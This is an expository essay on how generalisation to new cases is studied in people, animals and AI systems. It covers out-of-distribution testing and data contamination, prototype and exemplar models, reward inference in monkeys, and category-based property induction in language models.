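# Testing how AI systems generalise to new situations with the methods of naturalistic neuroscience

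## What does it mean to generalise to a case never seen before?

Generalisation is the use of past experience to respond appropriately to a new case. People, animals and learning machines constantly meet new things, so psychologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists all study generalisation, sometimes under different names. *A roadmap to reverse engineering real-world generalization* (Herholz, Fortier and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with a person deciding whether to pet an unknown animal. The animal has short legs and fur and is about a metre long. It may be a capybara (a South American rodent) or a wombat (an Australian marsupial), and according to the paper only the wombat can be dangerous to people. The two look so alike that a still picture is not enough to tell them apart. It would help to see the animal move, hear it, know where it is (in Tasmania, a wombat is the better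 guess) or already know something about similar animals.

Herholz and colleagues were replying to *How do we generalize?* (2021), in which Taylor, Cortese and colleagues set out to decide between two accounts of how the brain generalises and ended up accepting both. The paper defines generalisation by its outcome, as an appropriate response to something novel that draws on experience, whatever mechanism produced it. In its standard example, someone bitten by a German Shepherd becomes anxious around other large dogs but stays comfortable with the neighbour's chihuahua. In a less obvious example, a new colleague arrives in a velvet dress, you remember a college friend who wore velvet and loved opera, and you wonder whether the colleague likes opera too. Many researchers would count the second example as generalisation, but some specialists in animal learning use the word only for the spread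 of a response to similar things, and call looser associations "transfer" or something else.

The broad definition suits a comparison between people and machines because it assumes nothing about how either works. Its drawback is that two subjects can give the same good answer for unrelated reasons. Taylor and colleagues themselves warn against inferring a mechanism from a successful response.

One common way to respond sensibly to a new case is category-based inference, which means expecting what one has learned about one member of a category to hold for another. *Latent Taxonomies* (Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from psychological research of 1990, in which people who learn that robins have sesamoid bones expect sparrows to have them too, but are much less sure about whales. This kind of inference only helps once the person has some idea of the category, and a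 picture can leave that unclear, as the furry animal shows. Context, meaning the setting of a case, often makes the category clear. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) cites a classic demonstration in which people may take the same vessel for a bowl when the setting suggests soup and for a vase when it suggests flowers.

### When is a case really new?

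In machine learning, researchers usually collect a set of examples, train a model on most of them and test it on the rest. This is called a within-distribution test because the test examples, though new to the model, come from the same source as the training examples. Classical learning theory assumes that every example is drawn independently from one probability distribution. Under that assumption, mathematicians can prove that a suitable model fitted to enough examples will very probably make few errors on new examples from that distribution.

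An out-of-distribution test uses material from a different source or of a different kind. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a model that learns from one hospital's medical images and then has to handle another hospital's. Ilievski and colleagues note that theory offers no guarantees for this kind of generalisation in the general case. A good score on held-out images from the first hospital is strong evidence of how the model will do on the next image from that hospital, but much weaker evidence of how it will do at the second, so it has to be tested there too.

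All of this assumes we know what the learner learned from, but nobody knows this for people. A volunteer in an experiment has decades of unrecorded experience, so even a newly invented shape may resemble a childhood toy. Taylor and colleagues say that in psychology and neuroscience, the line between the two kinds of test often depends on the study's variables and goals.

One way round the problem is to measure unfamiliarity by its effect on behaviour. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) compares how accurately people recognise objects in undistorted pictures and under 65 conditions, each one level of one type of distortion. Accuracy differed significantly from the undistorted baseline in all but 7 conditions, although it stayed above chance in 54 of the 65. Each condition gets a score based on an effect size, which is the difference between its average accuracy and the baseline average,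 divided by the spread of the baseline. A picture can therefore be more or less out-of-distribution, which seems right. But the score measures difficulty, which is an imperfect stand-in for novelty. Heavy blur makes a picture hard to recognise even for someone who has looked at blurred pictures all their life.

A record of experience does exist, at least in principle, for models trained on much of the internet, but it is enormous and mostly private. Computer vision researchers ran into this problem early. For years they tested robustness with ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with added blur, noise, compression artefacts and similar defects. That worked for models trained on clean, curated photographs. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched a large web-scraped collection and easily found pictures with the same defects. A high score on blurred photographs may therefore mean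 either that a model has generalised to blur or that its training data contained many blurred pictures.

Li and colleagues responded by designing six distortions so odd that they should rarely occur online. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of small unrelated pictures with matching colours. Another breaks it into bent vertical lines. The distortions change a photograph's appearance but not its correct label. By a standard measure of distance between image collections, the new set is about 70 from the web data, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C. Li and colleagues also point out that models perform much worse on the new set, but this is weaker evidence, for the reason just given about blur.

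The more confident a tester can be that material is new to a web-trained model, the less that material tends to resemble ordinary life. People don't encounter dogs made of bent vertical lines, for example. A test of how a system will behave in the world needs material that is both realistic and known to be new to the system.

Text raises the same problem. In *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), the experimenters train a small model from scratch on machine-written short stories that should contain no typing errors, then add errors to its input. They can be nearly sure that typos are new to this model, but nobody can be so sure about a commercial one. Ilievski and colleagues report that ChatGPT did surprisingly well on tests published before its release and much worse on tests published after it, which suggests that the earlier questions had leaked into its training data.

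Published documentation rarely lets outsiders check whether a test case is new to a model. *What Carries Forward?* (Ul Islam and Zaman, 2026) compared the official documents for 41 language-model releases with 24 requirements for disclosing how developers trained the models. No release met the requirement on overlap between training and test data, not even the 14 most open ones, whose developers give substantial access to training code and data resources. The overlap requirement was strict, and some developers had reported overlap for selected tests. Only three releases met the requirement on which domains the training data came from.

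A model's score on one set of cases does not reliably predict its score on another, even when both sets are plainly out-of-distribution. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) scored models on several such sets over a period of further training. They found no general pattern after controlling for within-distribution performance. Doing better on one set went with doing better on another for some pairs and with doing worse for others, depending on the model. "Out-of-distribution" therefore describes a relation between a test and a training set, not a single ability that a model has more or less of.

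### The 2021 proposal

Herholz and colleagues wrote about how people generalise. They objected that laboratory studies rely on tightly controlled material, often for one sense at a time, whereas deciding about the wombat draws on sight, sound, place and memory together. They recommended combining three things.

- **Naturalistic, multimodal material**, such as films or lifelike tasks. The reason is ecological validity, the degree to which a finding holds in naturalistic situations. Material for several senses also allows researchers to find out which inferences a single sense can support and which need more than one.
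- **Deep sampling**, which means collecting a large amount of data from each of a few people. Scanning is expensive, so on a fixed budget more participants (wide sampling) means less data from each. A statistical model needs many data points before its estimates become stable. Herholz and colleagues hoped that if many laboratories worked this way, the field would eventually have a lot of data from a lot of people.
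- **Predictive modelling with computational controls**, for statistical rigour. An encoding model predicts a person's brain responses from features of what that person sees, hears or reads. It can help show what information a brain region carries, and it makes predictions about material that played no part in fitting it, which opens a way to study out-of-distribution generalisation.

In a traditional experiment, two stimuli differ in one respect, so a difference in response has one likely cause. Causes are harder to separate in a film, where many things change at once. Computational controls address this problem by removing or modelling rival explanations in the analysis when the experimenter could not remove them from the material. For example, researchers might model the purely visual and purely auditory parts of the response to a film to isolate a part that belongs to neither sense alone.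 The main weakness, as Herholz and colleagues concede, is that this only works for rival explanations that the researcher has thought of and can quantify.

The proposal is a short commentary that reports no experiment and contains no method for testing AI. Its first sentence calls adaptive behaviour, such as petting an unknown animal, "a yet unattainable goal" for artificial agents. That remark no longer describes current systems accurately. Li and colleagues compared 58 vision models with 19 people, who judged 11,400 distorted pictures in total, and found that the best models matched or beat the best human observers, whereas earlier comparisons had favoured people. But naming the object in a distorted picture is a far narrower ability than deciding how to act towards an unknown animal, so the result does not show that machines have all of the ability Herholz and colleagues had in mind.

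### A brain in a scanner and a language model

Functional magnetic resonance imaging, or fMRI, tracks brain activity indirectly, through blood oxygen. The scanner detects a signal from hydrogen nuclei in the tissue. The review *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations* explains that haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, weakens this signal once it has given up its oxygen, because it then distorts the surrounding magnetic field. When neurons in a region work harder they use more oxygen, but the flow of fresh blood usually rises by even more, so the signal goes up. The scanner records the signal in small blocks of tissue called voxels, each containing thousands of neurons. The strength of the signal is a less reliable guide to neural activity than it long seemed. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across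 the human cortex*, measured oxygen use alongside the ordinary signal while 40 people did tasks such as mental arithmetic. In about 40 per cent of the voxels where the signal changed significantly, oxygen use moved in the opposite direction. An encoding model could still predict the signal in such a voxel, but it is less clear what we could infer from that prediction about the neurons there.

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers make one. They first collect and filter vast amounts of text and often images or sound. In pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. In post-training, developers refine the model with selected examples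 and with reinforcement learning, which strengthens outputs that people or automatic checks rate highly. They then release it, usually inside a larger system with filters, web access or other tools. When someone uses the model, it receives a context (here, the text, images and sound it is given at the time) and produces its output token by token. Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning first. An AI agent is a model with extra software that lets it plan, remember things and operate tools.

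A language model can therefore draw on something like past experience in both its weights and its context. If a user describes the furry animal and mentions Tasmania, whatever the model has learned about wombats is in the weights, while the mention of Tasmania is in the context. The weights and the context are only roughly like a person's long-term memory and present surroundings.

How such a model generalises matters to developers because they can test only a limited number of situations before release, and users will supply others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. Herholz and colleagues chose lifelike material, a great deal of data per subject, and predictions checked on unseen cases for studying people, who tire, remember the last session,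 are expensive to scan, and whose brain activity can be measured only indirectly, through blood flow. The same methods seem a reasonable response to the evaluation gap, but AI systems have few of these limitations and have others, such as a training history that outsiders cannot see. It is therefore an open question which parts of the proposal carry over to AI systems and which only made up for the difficulty of studying people.

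## How do people and animals infer what to expect from something new?

Suppose you see Dave in front of a house, and a week later you see Jan in front of the same house. You may assume that they live there together, although you have never seen them side by side. Taylor and colleagues give an example like this of an inference that links separate experiences. They set out to decide between two accounts of generalisation. Both can explain the inference, but they differ on when the brain links Dave and Jan.

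On the first account, memory integration, the brain makes the connection during learning. When you see Jan at the house, the house reminds you of Dave, and the brain stores a combined memory that links all three. If someone later asks whether Dave knows Jan, you only have to recall that memory. On the second account, on-the-fly inference, the brain stores two separate memories and connects them when the question comes up. A computational model called REMERGE shows how this could work in the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that quickly records individual events. Thinking of Dave activates the memory of Dave at the house. The retrieved house then serves as a new cue, which activates the memory of Jan.

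People who merge memories may confuse what they inferred with what they saw, and become sure that they once met Dave and Jan together. They also have to merge the memories before they know which ones will matter. Inferring on the fly avoids that problem and keeps the original memories intact, but people then have more to work out when they make a decision.

In the laboratory version, participants see picture A with picture B, and later B with C, usually one to three times each. They then choose the picture that goes with A. People could choose C correctly either by merging the memories as they learn or by combining separate memories at the test, so researchers have to look for other signs, such as brain activity during learning. Taylor and colleagues report good evidence of merging in some experiments, good evidence of combining at the test in others, and signs of both within a single task.

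The two accounts are also hard to separate. Once someone has worked out on the fly that A goes with C, the result can return to the hippocampus and become a new, merged memory. Memories can also merge during sleep or quiet rest, when the hippocampus replays earlier events. A person who began with separate memories may therefore have a combined one by the time of a test. This is why Taylor and colleagues accepted both accounts. That seems the right reading of the evidence, but a theory that allows either mechanism predicts little until somebody works out when each one operates.

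### Similar things, linked things and rules

The inference can work even if Dave and Jan are nothing alike. Taylor and colleagues call this relational generalisation, because it relies on a learned link between things that may be very different. In a classic experiment, Brogden repeatedly presented dogs with a light and a bell together, then paired the bell alone with a shock. The dogs then reacted to the light as well, although no shock had ever followed it.

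Similarity-based generalisation is more familiar. After Pavlov's dogs learned that a certain sound meant food, they also salivated at similar sounds. A learned response to a 400-hertz tone spreads more strongly to a 350-hertz tone than to a 200-hertz one, because the brain's response to 350 hertz is more like its response to 400.

In rule-based generalisation, the learner applies a principle that can usually be put into words. Taylor and colleagues describe a 1998 experiment in which people predicted whether foods would cause an allergic reaction. The training cases followed a hidden rule that a combination of foods had the opposite effect to each food alone. After the same training, which showed that food A caused a reaction, some participants predicted that A and B together would cause one too, which is generalisation by similarity. Others had noticed the rule and predicted that the combination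 would be safe.

Rules are especially relevant to out-of-distribution cases because a rule about colour, for example, applies to anything with a colour, however strange it is in other ways. Casale, Roeder and Ashby (2012), in *Analogical transfer in perceptual categorization*, tested whether people do apply rules to unfamiliar cases. Participants sorted patches of stripes that varied in width and tilt. Each patch can be plotted as a point on a graph, with width on one axis and tilt on the other. For some participants, the border between the two categories ran parallel to an axis, so a simple rule such as "steep stripes are A" was enough. For others, the border ran diagonally, and they had to combine width and tilt in a way that is hard to describe, because the closest verbal rule, "a patch belongs to A if it has more bars than the bars are upright", makes little sense.

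Everyone trained on patches from one region of the map and then sorted patches from another region, where the same border separated the categories. In all three experiments, people transferred the simple rule almost perfectly but showed no sign of transfer with the diagonal border. Casale and colleagues had predicted this from a theory called COVIS, which assumes two learning systems. One tests rules that people can state, while the other slowly links responses to regions of the map and so can't guide responses in a region where people haven't practised.

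Results from pigeons complicate this explanation. In *Testing analogical rule transfer in pigeons (Columba livia)*, Qadri, Ashby and colleagues gave eight birds much the same task, and seven learned it. On patches from the new region, the three birds with the simple border chose correctly 64, 64 and 81 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The four with the diagonal border scored between 32 and 47 per cent. This looks like a weaker version of the human result, but the pigeons had learned the two kinds of category at about the same speed, in 31 and 28 sessions on average. People and macaques learn the simple kind faster, and we would expect the pigeons to have done so too if they were using rules.

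Qadri and colleagues compared several mathematical models with the birds' choices and found that simple association could explain them, provided that each dimension forms its own associations. Suppose a pigeon has learned to peck red for shallow stripes and cyan for steep ones. A patch in the new region has an unfamiliar width, which favours neither colour, and a familiar tilt, which determines the choice. The pigeon can therefore choose correctly without a rule. With a diagonal border, both the width and the tilt lie outside the range of training, so the old associations help little. People may still have used a rule, since their transfer was nearly perfect while two of the three pigeons did clearly worse than in training, but success in an untrained region is not enough to prove it.

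People can also fail to see where else a rule they have learned applies. Edmunds, Inkster and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of cross-modality analogical transfer in perceptual categorization*, trained students on pictures of a line in a box, whose length and height varied. The students then sorted tones that varied in duration and pitch and followed the same abstract pattern. They did no better than a control group with no training, whichever type of category they had learned. This may be because the task changed from sight to sound, because the rule involved two dimensions and so was harder than Casale's, or because students took the tones for the start of an unrelated task.

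### Averages or examples?

Psychologists who study categories ask a closely related question about whether memories are merged or kept separate, and they have expressed the competing answers as formulas. In the prototype model, people store a summary of each category, such as the average of its members, and compare a new item with that summary. In the exemplar model, they store the individual members and compare the new item with all of them.

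Bowman, Iwashita and Zeithamova (2020), in *Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning*, give the standard equations for the prototype and exemplar models. Both models assume that perceived similarity falls with distance as exp(−c·d), where d is the distance between two items and c is a person's sensitivity, meaning how quickly similarity falls. If c is 1, items that are zero, one and two units apart have similarities of 1, 0.37 and 0.14. When items have several features, d is the sum of the differences, each weighted by how much attention the person pays to that feature. The exemplar model adds up the similarities to all the stored members of a category. In both models, the probability of answering "A" is the similarity to A divided by the combined similarity to A and B.

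The models can disagree sharply. In an invented example, items differ on a single scale and sensitivity is 1. Category A has members at 1 and 9, category B has members at 7 and 8, and the new item is at 5.5.

| Model | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | More likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | The average is 5, at distance 0.5: 0.607 | The average is 7.5, at distance 2: 0.135 | A, with probability 0.607 / 0.742 = 0.82 |
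| Exemplar | Distances 4.5 and 3.5: 0.011 + 0.030 = 0.041 | Distances 1.5 and 2.5: 0.223 + 0.082 = 0.305 | B, with probability 0.305 / 0.346 = 0.88 |

The new item is close to the average of category A but not to any actual member of A. In the exemplar model, similarity falls so quickly with distance that A's two distant members contribute very little, and the nearer members of B make B a much stronger match.

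This case is deliberately extreme. In most categories the average lies near many of the members, and the models usually give the same answer. Bowman and colleagues point out that the prototype model would fit a person's choices quite well even if that person relied purely on stored examples. To tell the models apart, an experimenter needs test items on which their predictions differ, and enough answers to detect a small advantage for one model.

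Bowman and colleagues built such an experiment around two imaginary species, Febbles and Badoons. The cartoon animals had eight features with two versions each, such as a straight or a curled tail. Participants studied four animals of each species, each of which differed from its species' prototype in exactly two features. They classified these and other animals in four tests spread through the learning phase and in a longer final test. The analysis covered 29 people, who lay in an fMRI scanner throughout.

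Their answers during learning showed signs of both kinds of memory. People were more accurate on animals closer to the prototype, as the prototype model predicts. But they also classified the animals they had studied more accurately than new ones equally far from the prototype (83 against 77 per cent), which only the exemplar model predicts. By the final test, the advantage for studied animals was no longer statistically significant. Bowman and colleagues also fitted both models to each person's choices. In the first half of learning, neither model fitted reliably better for 66 per cent of participants. In the final test, the prototype model fitted better for 66 per cent.

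The researchers used each model to calculate how similar every test animal was to what the person would have stored under that model. They then looked for brain regions where the fMRI signal rose and fell with this similarity. During learning, the signal followed the prototype model in the front part of the hippocampus and in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the front of the brain. It followed the exemplar model in parts of the outer frontal and parietal cortex. Earlier imaging studies had found one or the other using different tasks, so it was unclear whether the brain held both at once. Here both appeared within one task, although only the prototype signals remained in the final test.

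Other studies cast doubt on whether each region has a fixed role, so a scan may not show which kind of memory someone is using. *From cognitive abstraction to adaptive behavior*, a study of concept learning in autistic adolescents, found a prototype signal in the right lateral occipital cortex, towards the back of the brain, where Bowman and colleagues had expected exemplar signals.

### Passing a reward from one picture to another

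Category-based inference also works when the members of a category look nothing alike. Xiaochuan Pan, Masamichi Sakagami and colleagues studied this in monkeys while recording from single neurons. *Dissociable functions of reward inference in the lateral prefrontal cortex* (Tanaka, Pan and colleagues, 2015) describes the experiments step by step.

The monkeys first learned two sequences of images, A1–B1–C1 and A2–B2–C2. After seeing A1, a monkey had to choose B1 over B2 and then C1 over C2 to earn water. The monkeys also learned to start each sequence from its second or third image. A1, B1 and C1 formed a category only because of their role in the task.

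The experimenters then made the rewards unequal. They showed C1 with 0.4 millilitres of water and C2 with 0.2, or the other way round, and switched the arrangement at random between blocks of trials. Ordinary sequence trials beginning with A1 or A2 came next. The sequence containing the C image paired with more water now led to the larger reward, but the monkeys had not yet seen this happen in the current block. If they relied only on their memory of the reward that followed A1 last time, they would often be wrong.

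On the first trial, the monkeys made more mistakes choosing B when the sequence would end in the smaller reward, presumably because they were less motivated. They must already have had some expectation about the reward when the A image appeared.

*Reward prediction based on stimulus categorization in primate lateral prefrontal cortex* (2008) reports that some neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the front of the brain, responded according to the expected reward, whichever image was on the screen. Others responded to a combination of reward and category. One of these might respond strongly when the monkey expected a large reward, but only if the image belonged to the first sequence. These neurons responded this way even to images that the monkey had not yet seen lead to that reward, as long as another image in the same category had just been paired with it.

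However, the monkeys had seen the same six images many times under both reward arrangements. They could have memorised that whenever C1 brings the large reward, A1 does too, without inferring it. Neurons in the striatum, a structure beneath the cortex with a major role in reward learning, also distinguished the two reward conditions from the first trial. *Reward associations do not explain transitive inference* calls learned links with reward a nearly universal confound in attempts to show logical learning in animals.

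Pan, Fan and colleagues (2014), in *Reward Inference by Primate Prefrontal and Striatal Neurons*, closed the loophole with new images. The monkeys learned 462 pairs of them, matching one image in each pair with B1 and the other with B2. Rewards were equal at this stage, and none of the new images had appeared with C1 or C2. The experimenters then showed C1 and C2 with their unequal rewards, as before, and began the next sequence with one of the new images. To predict the reward, a monkey had to connect the new image with B1, B1 with C1, and C1 with the large reward.

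The monkeys' choices again showed that they expected the right amount of reward. Prefrontal neurons distinguished large from small rewards the first time a new image appeared in these trials. Striatal neurons began to do so only at the second presentation, after the monkey had experienced the reward that followed the image.

The striatal neurons could still make a simpler inference. If the first image of a pair had led to the small reward, for example, its partner had to bring the large one, because there were only two possible rewards. The neurons responded correctly to the partner the first time it appeared. Tanaka and colleagues conclude that prefrontal neurons can use an abstract code for the category, whereas striatal neurons depend on links between particular images and rewards.

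If Pan and colleagues had averaged the responses to several presentations of each image, this difference might have disappeared. Taylor and colleagues warn that the brain may infer an answer once and then retrieve it, so researchers who repeat a question can mistake memory for inference. Testers can repeat an AI model's first encounter with an image as often as they like, which they can't do with an animal.

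Recordings from two regions don't establish where in the brain the inference was made. The prefrontal neurons in the monkeys might only have been reading out an answer worked out in the hippocampus. The closest comparable human study pointed to the hippocampus instead of the lateral prefrontal cortex, but it looked at different regions and averaged over repeated presentations. It is also unclear how the monkeys made the inference. They may have attached the reward to a merged memory of the whole category as soon as C1 changed value, or followed the chain of separate links when the new image appeared. Both would give the right expectation on the first trial, so that expectation can't show which they did.

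Recordings also cannot show whether an animal needs the recorded activity. In *Distinct roles of monkey OFC-subcortical pathways in adaptive behavior* (2024), Oyama, Majima and colleagues later tested this for related abilities by temporarily silencing particular connections. They trained two macaques to choose between images worth one to five drops of juice. Partway through a session the values reversed, so the five-drop image became worth one drop. The monkeys needed 30 to 50 trials to adjust when the images were new that day, but only three to five when the set was familiar. With the familiar set, they had learned that only two arrangements of values were possible, so after a few surprising rewards they could infer the values of images they had not yet tried since the reversal.

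Both abilities depended on the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, but on different connections from it. When Oyama and colleagues silenced its connection to part of the caudate nucleus, in the striatum, the monkeys adjusted more slowly through direct experience. When they silenced its connection to part of the thalamus, a relay station in the middle of the brain, the monkeys were worse at inferring the new values. Each manipulation left the other ability largely unaffected.

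This is stronger evidence than a recording, although it comes from only two animals. It fits the broad idea that the striatum matters most for learning from experience. But the monkeys only had to recognise which of two known arrangements was in force, and Pan and colleagues did find striatal neurons that reflect this simple kind of inference. The two results are compatible, because Oyama and colleagues silenced only one of the striatum's inputs, and neurons can carry information that the animal's choice does not depend on. Together they show that it is risky to conclude that an inference happens in a brain area because neurons there reflect it.

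### From a few members to a whole category

The monkeys had to generalise a single fact from one member of a category to another. People often know something about several members, and some of those facts are more informative than others. In *Category-Based Induction*, Osherson, Smith and colleagues (1990) studied which arguments from such facts people find convincing. A typical argument starts from one or more premises, such as that robins have a certain property, and concludes that sparrows or all birds have it. The researchers chose properties that participants knew little about, so that judgements would depend on the animals.

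People find an argument from robins to sparrows stronger than one from robins to geese, because sparrows are more similar to robins. Typicality also matters, so people are readier to believe something of all birds if it is true of robins than if it is true of penguins. Diverse premises strengthen an argument too. People find it more likely that all mammals share a property if hippopotamuses and hamsters have it than if hippopotamuses and rhinoceroses do.

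Osherson and colleagues explained these effects with what they called the similarity-coverage model:

strength of the argument = α × similarity + (1 − α) × coverage

Similarity means the similarity between the animal in the conclusion and the premise animal closest to it. Coverage is based on the smallest familiar category that includes all the animals in the argument. It is the average similarity between each member of that category and the premise animal closest to that member. The number α, between 0 and 1, is the weight a person gives to similarity. If the conclusion is about the whole category, similarity and coverage become the same average, so the argument's strength equals its coverage.

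An invented example shows why diverse premises help. Suppose there are only four mammals: hippopotamuses, rhinoceroses, hamsters and mice. Each has a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.9 to the other animal of its size, and 0.2 to the two animals of the other size. If the premises are about hippopotamuses and rhinoceroses, coverage is (1 + 1 + 0.2 + 0.2) / 4, or 0.6. If they are about hippopotamuses and hamsters, coverage is (1 + 0.9 + 1 + 0.9) / 4, or 0.95, because every mammal is now either in the premises or similar to one that is. Typicality also raises coverage. A premise about robins covers birds better than one about penguins, because robins are fairly similar to most other birds and penguins are not.

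The formula also reproduces a mistake that people make. They tend to find the argument from robins to all birds stronger than the argument from robins to ostriches. But the argument about ostriches must be at least as strong, because whatever is true of all birds is true of ostriches. Suppose that robins have an average similarity of 0.6 to birds in general and 0.2 to ostriches, and that α is 0.5. The conclusion about all birds then has a strength of 0.6, while the conclusion about ostriches has a strength of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.4. Because the model describes human judgement, including its errors, a learner could differ from it by reasoning better. This matters when researchers use the model as a standard for other learners, as they have since done with language models.

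The formula has no term for the property itself. This is fine for obscure facts about anatomy, but outside the laboratory people usually know something about why a property occurs. Someone who learns that one animal at a waterhole is ill may worry about every species that drinks there, whether or not the animals are alike. The formula also can't show how people reach their judgements. It can predict how strong an argument will seem to a person, but not whether that person compared stored examples, consulted a summary of the category or reasoned explicitly about how varied the evidence was.

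### Which mechanism operates when?

The best-supported answer is that expectations depend on resemblance. According to Taylor and colleagues, people tend to rely on a prototype when the members of a category look very similar, and on individual examples when they vary. Similarly, people are more likely to merge two linked events when their contexts are similar, and to keep them apart when the contexts differ.

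Timing also affects whether memories merge. One experiment found more evidence of merging when the overlapping events fell on the same day than when they fell on consecutive days. This is probably because neurons active in forming one memory remain easy to recruit for a while, so the next memory uses some of the same cells. But learning events closer together does not always increase merging. In another experiment, people merged A–B and B–C more often when they learned them in separate blocks than when the two were mixed together. Perhaps the first memory has to be reasonably firm before a second can merge with it.

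Evidence suggests that learners sometimes use general knowledge before they draw on particular cases. The experiment with Febbles and Badoons found no sign that examples came first. In another study, general information guided people early in learning, and individual examples did so only later. Children also acquire a good deal of general knowledge before their memory for specific events matures.

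The form of the task can also change the mechanism. Taylor and colleagues cite evidence that people with amnesia can still learn to tell members of a single category from non-members, and that this may depend on the striatum. Learning to tell two categories apart may depend more on the hippocampus. *Functional imaging analyses reveal prototype and exemplar representations*, a brain-imaging study of the single-category task, found both kinds of representation, but only exemplar signals in the hippocampus. It suggests that the lack of prototype signals there could help explain why people with poor memories do fairly well on such tasks. Bowman and colleagues, who used two categories, had found prototype signals in the front of the hippocampus.

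Finally, people differ in whether they tend to learn rules or memorise examples, even on the same task. *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences* treats this tendency as a lasting trait that is separate from working memory. To distinguish the two strategies, one of its tasks teaches participants to sort pairs of shapes into "blickets", which match in form or colour, and "daxes", which match in neither. Some of the later test items look like a training item from the correct category, so memory and the rule both give the right answer. Others look like a training item but can be classified correctly only with the rule, and a third group follows the rule without resembling anything from training.

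A person who has grasped the rule and a person who has memorised the examples can get identical scores on the first group of items. A tester who uses only such items cannot tell the two mechanisms apart or know that the two people will answer the other items differently.

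## Do language models extend properties along categories?

If a user mentions that robins have sesamoid bones and a language model responds that sparrows have them too, the model may have extended the property from one bird to another, or its training data may have included information about sparrows' bones. Researchers therefore often replace the obscure properties used in human experiments with invented ones, such as being "daxable" or having "feps".

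Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022), in *A Property Induction Framework for Neural Language Models*, tested this on three models with 206 to 355 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. They first trained each model to judge whether sentences such as "a cat has fur" were true. They then adjusted its weights until it accepted a new fact, such as that robins can dax, and measured how readily it accepted the same claim about other animals. The models extended new properties more readily within a category than outside it.

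A year later, *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models* (Han, Ransom and colleagues, 2023) compared OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 110 people. It tested for eleven of the effects that Osherson and colleagues had described, using arguments about mammals, birds and vehicles. GPT-3.5 often responded to superficial details, such as which argument came first. GPT-4, like people, showed the effects of similarity and typicality, and judged an argument stronger when its conclusion covered a narrower category.

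By human standards, GPT-4 misjudged arguments that an extra premise should weaken. If flies have some property, bees may well have it too. But if orangutans also have it, the property no longer looks specific to insects, and people tend to become less confident that bees have it. GPT-4 consistently preferred the argument with the extra animal, often on the grounds that more examples strengthen a conclusion.

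GPT-4 usually rated arguments about all mammals or all birds as stronger when the evidence was varied, as textbooks predict, whereas the human participants showed no reliable preference. GPT-4 may have learned this from the psychological literature, where hippopotamuses and hamsters are a stock example. The published results come from whichever of four prompts worked best, so they probably slightly overstate the model's performance.

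### Resemblance or category?

A model could pass many of these tests by resemblance alone, since members of a category are usually alike. To distinguish the use of category membership from the use of resemblance, a tester needs members that are unlike the rest and non-members that resemble the category. In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) found such cases with a similarity measure based on human judgements. On this measure, bees are closer to birds in general (0.92) than penguins are (0.82).

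Researchers asked four models with 2 to 9 billion weights questions such as whether corgis are daxable, given that dogs are. The models answered according to category in 79 to 90 per cent of cases, where guessing would give 50. When the premise mentioned one invented property and the question another, the models correctly answered "no" at least 83 per cent of the time, so their answers did not depend only on whether a corgi is a dog.

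But the models were also more likely to answer "yes" the more similar the two things were, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.68. Rodriguez and colleagues intervened on the models' internal activity to find the parts responsible for these answers, and found information about category and similarity mixed together in those parts. People show a similar mixture, and are more willing to extend a property of birds to robins than to penguins even though they agree that both are birds.

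These experiments can't show how a model learned to group dogs with corgis, because it was trained on a huge amount of text about both. Researchers have to invent the categories as well as the properties to study how such groupings are learned.

### Eight invented entities

Sobotka and colleagues built a family tree with eight entities at the ends of its branches, named, for example, "bisder" and "ruper". The tree forks at three levels, so the entities form two groups of four, each made up of two pairs. Their properties are nonsense phrases such as "gruffles deakly". All eight entities have two properties in common, each group of four has two more, and each pair has another two. Partners in a pair therefore share six properties, entities in the same group but different pairs share four, and entities in different groups share two.

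The training text states only which entity has which property, in 30 different sentence patterns. It never mentions the categories, so a model can discover them only from the properties that entities share.

The researchers then taught the model a new property, the "probe", for only one member of a pair. For example, the model reads that bisder chubbles bragely but never whether ruper does. Each of the six entities outside the pair gets its own "control" property, such as "chubbles rourly". The model reads the probe and each control equally often, and each with exactly one entity. If it then assigns a higher probability to "ruper chubbles bragely" than to "ruper chubbles rourly", the likely reason is that ruper has more in common with bisder than with the entity that chubbles rourly.

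Sobotka and colleagues taught these facts to two families of open models, Pythia (70 million to 2.8 billion weights) and OLMo 2 (1 and 7 billion). They resumed pre-training from a checkpoint, a copy of a model's weights saved partway through, using the original kind of text. For 5,000 steps they mixed in the invented facts, which made up about 2 to 4 per cent of the tokens. They ran each of the main experiments three times with different random seeds, and each seed produced new names, properties and places in the tree. Ten of the twelve sentence patterns in the test did not occur in the training text.

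They summarise the result in a number called the induction advantage:

induction advantage = average over test sentences of [log p(probe | target) − average over controls of log p(control | target)]

The target is the entity that never appeared with the probe, here ruper, and p is the probability that the model gives to a property after reading the target's name in a sentence. The logarithms are natural, and a log-probability closer to zero means a more probable property. Suppose the average log-probability is −4 for the probe and −6 for the controls. The induction advantage is then −4 − (−6) = 2, so the model gives the property of ruper's partner about e², or 7.4, times the probability of a typical control (about 1.8 per cent compared with 0.25 per cent). Log-probabilities of −14 and −16 would give the same advantage, although the model would almost never produce either property. The induction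 advantage therefore measures relative probability, and a model with a high advantage may still rarely assert the inferred fact.

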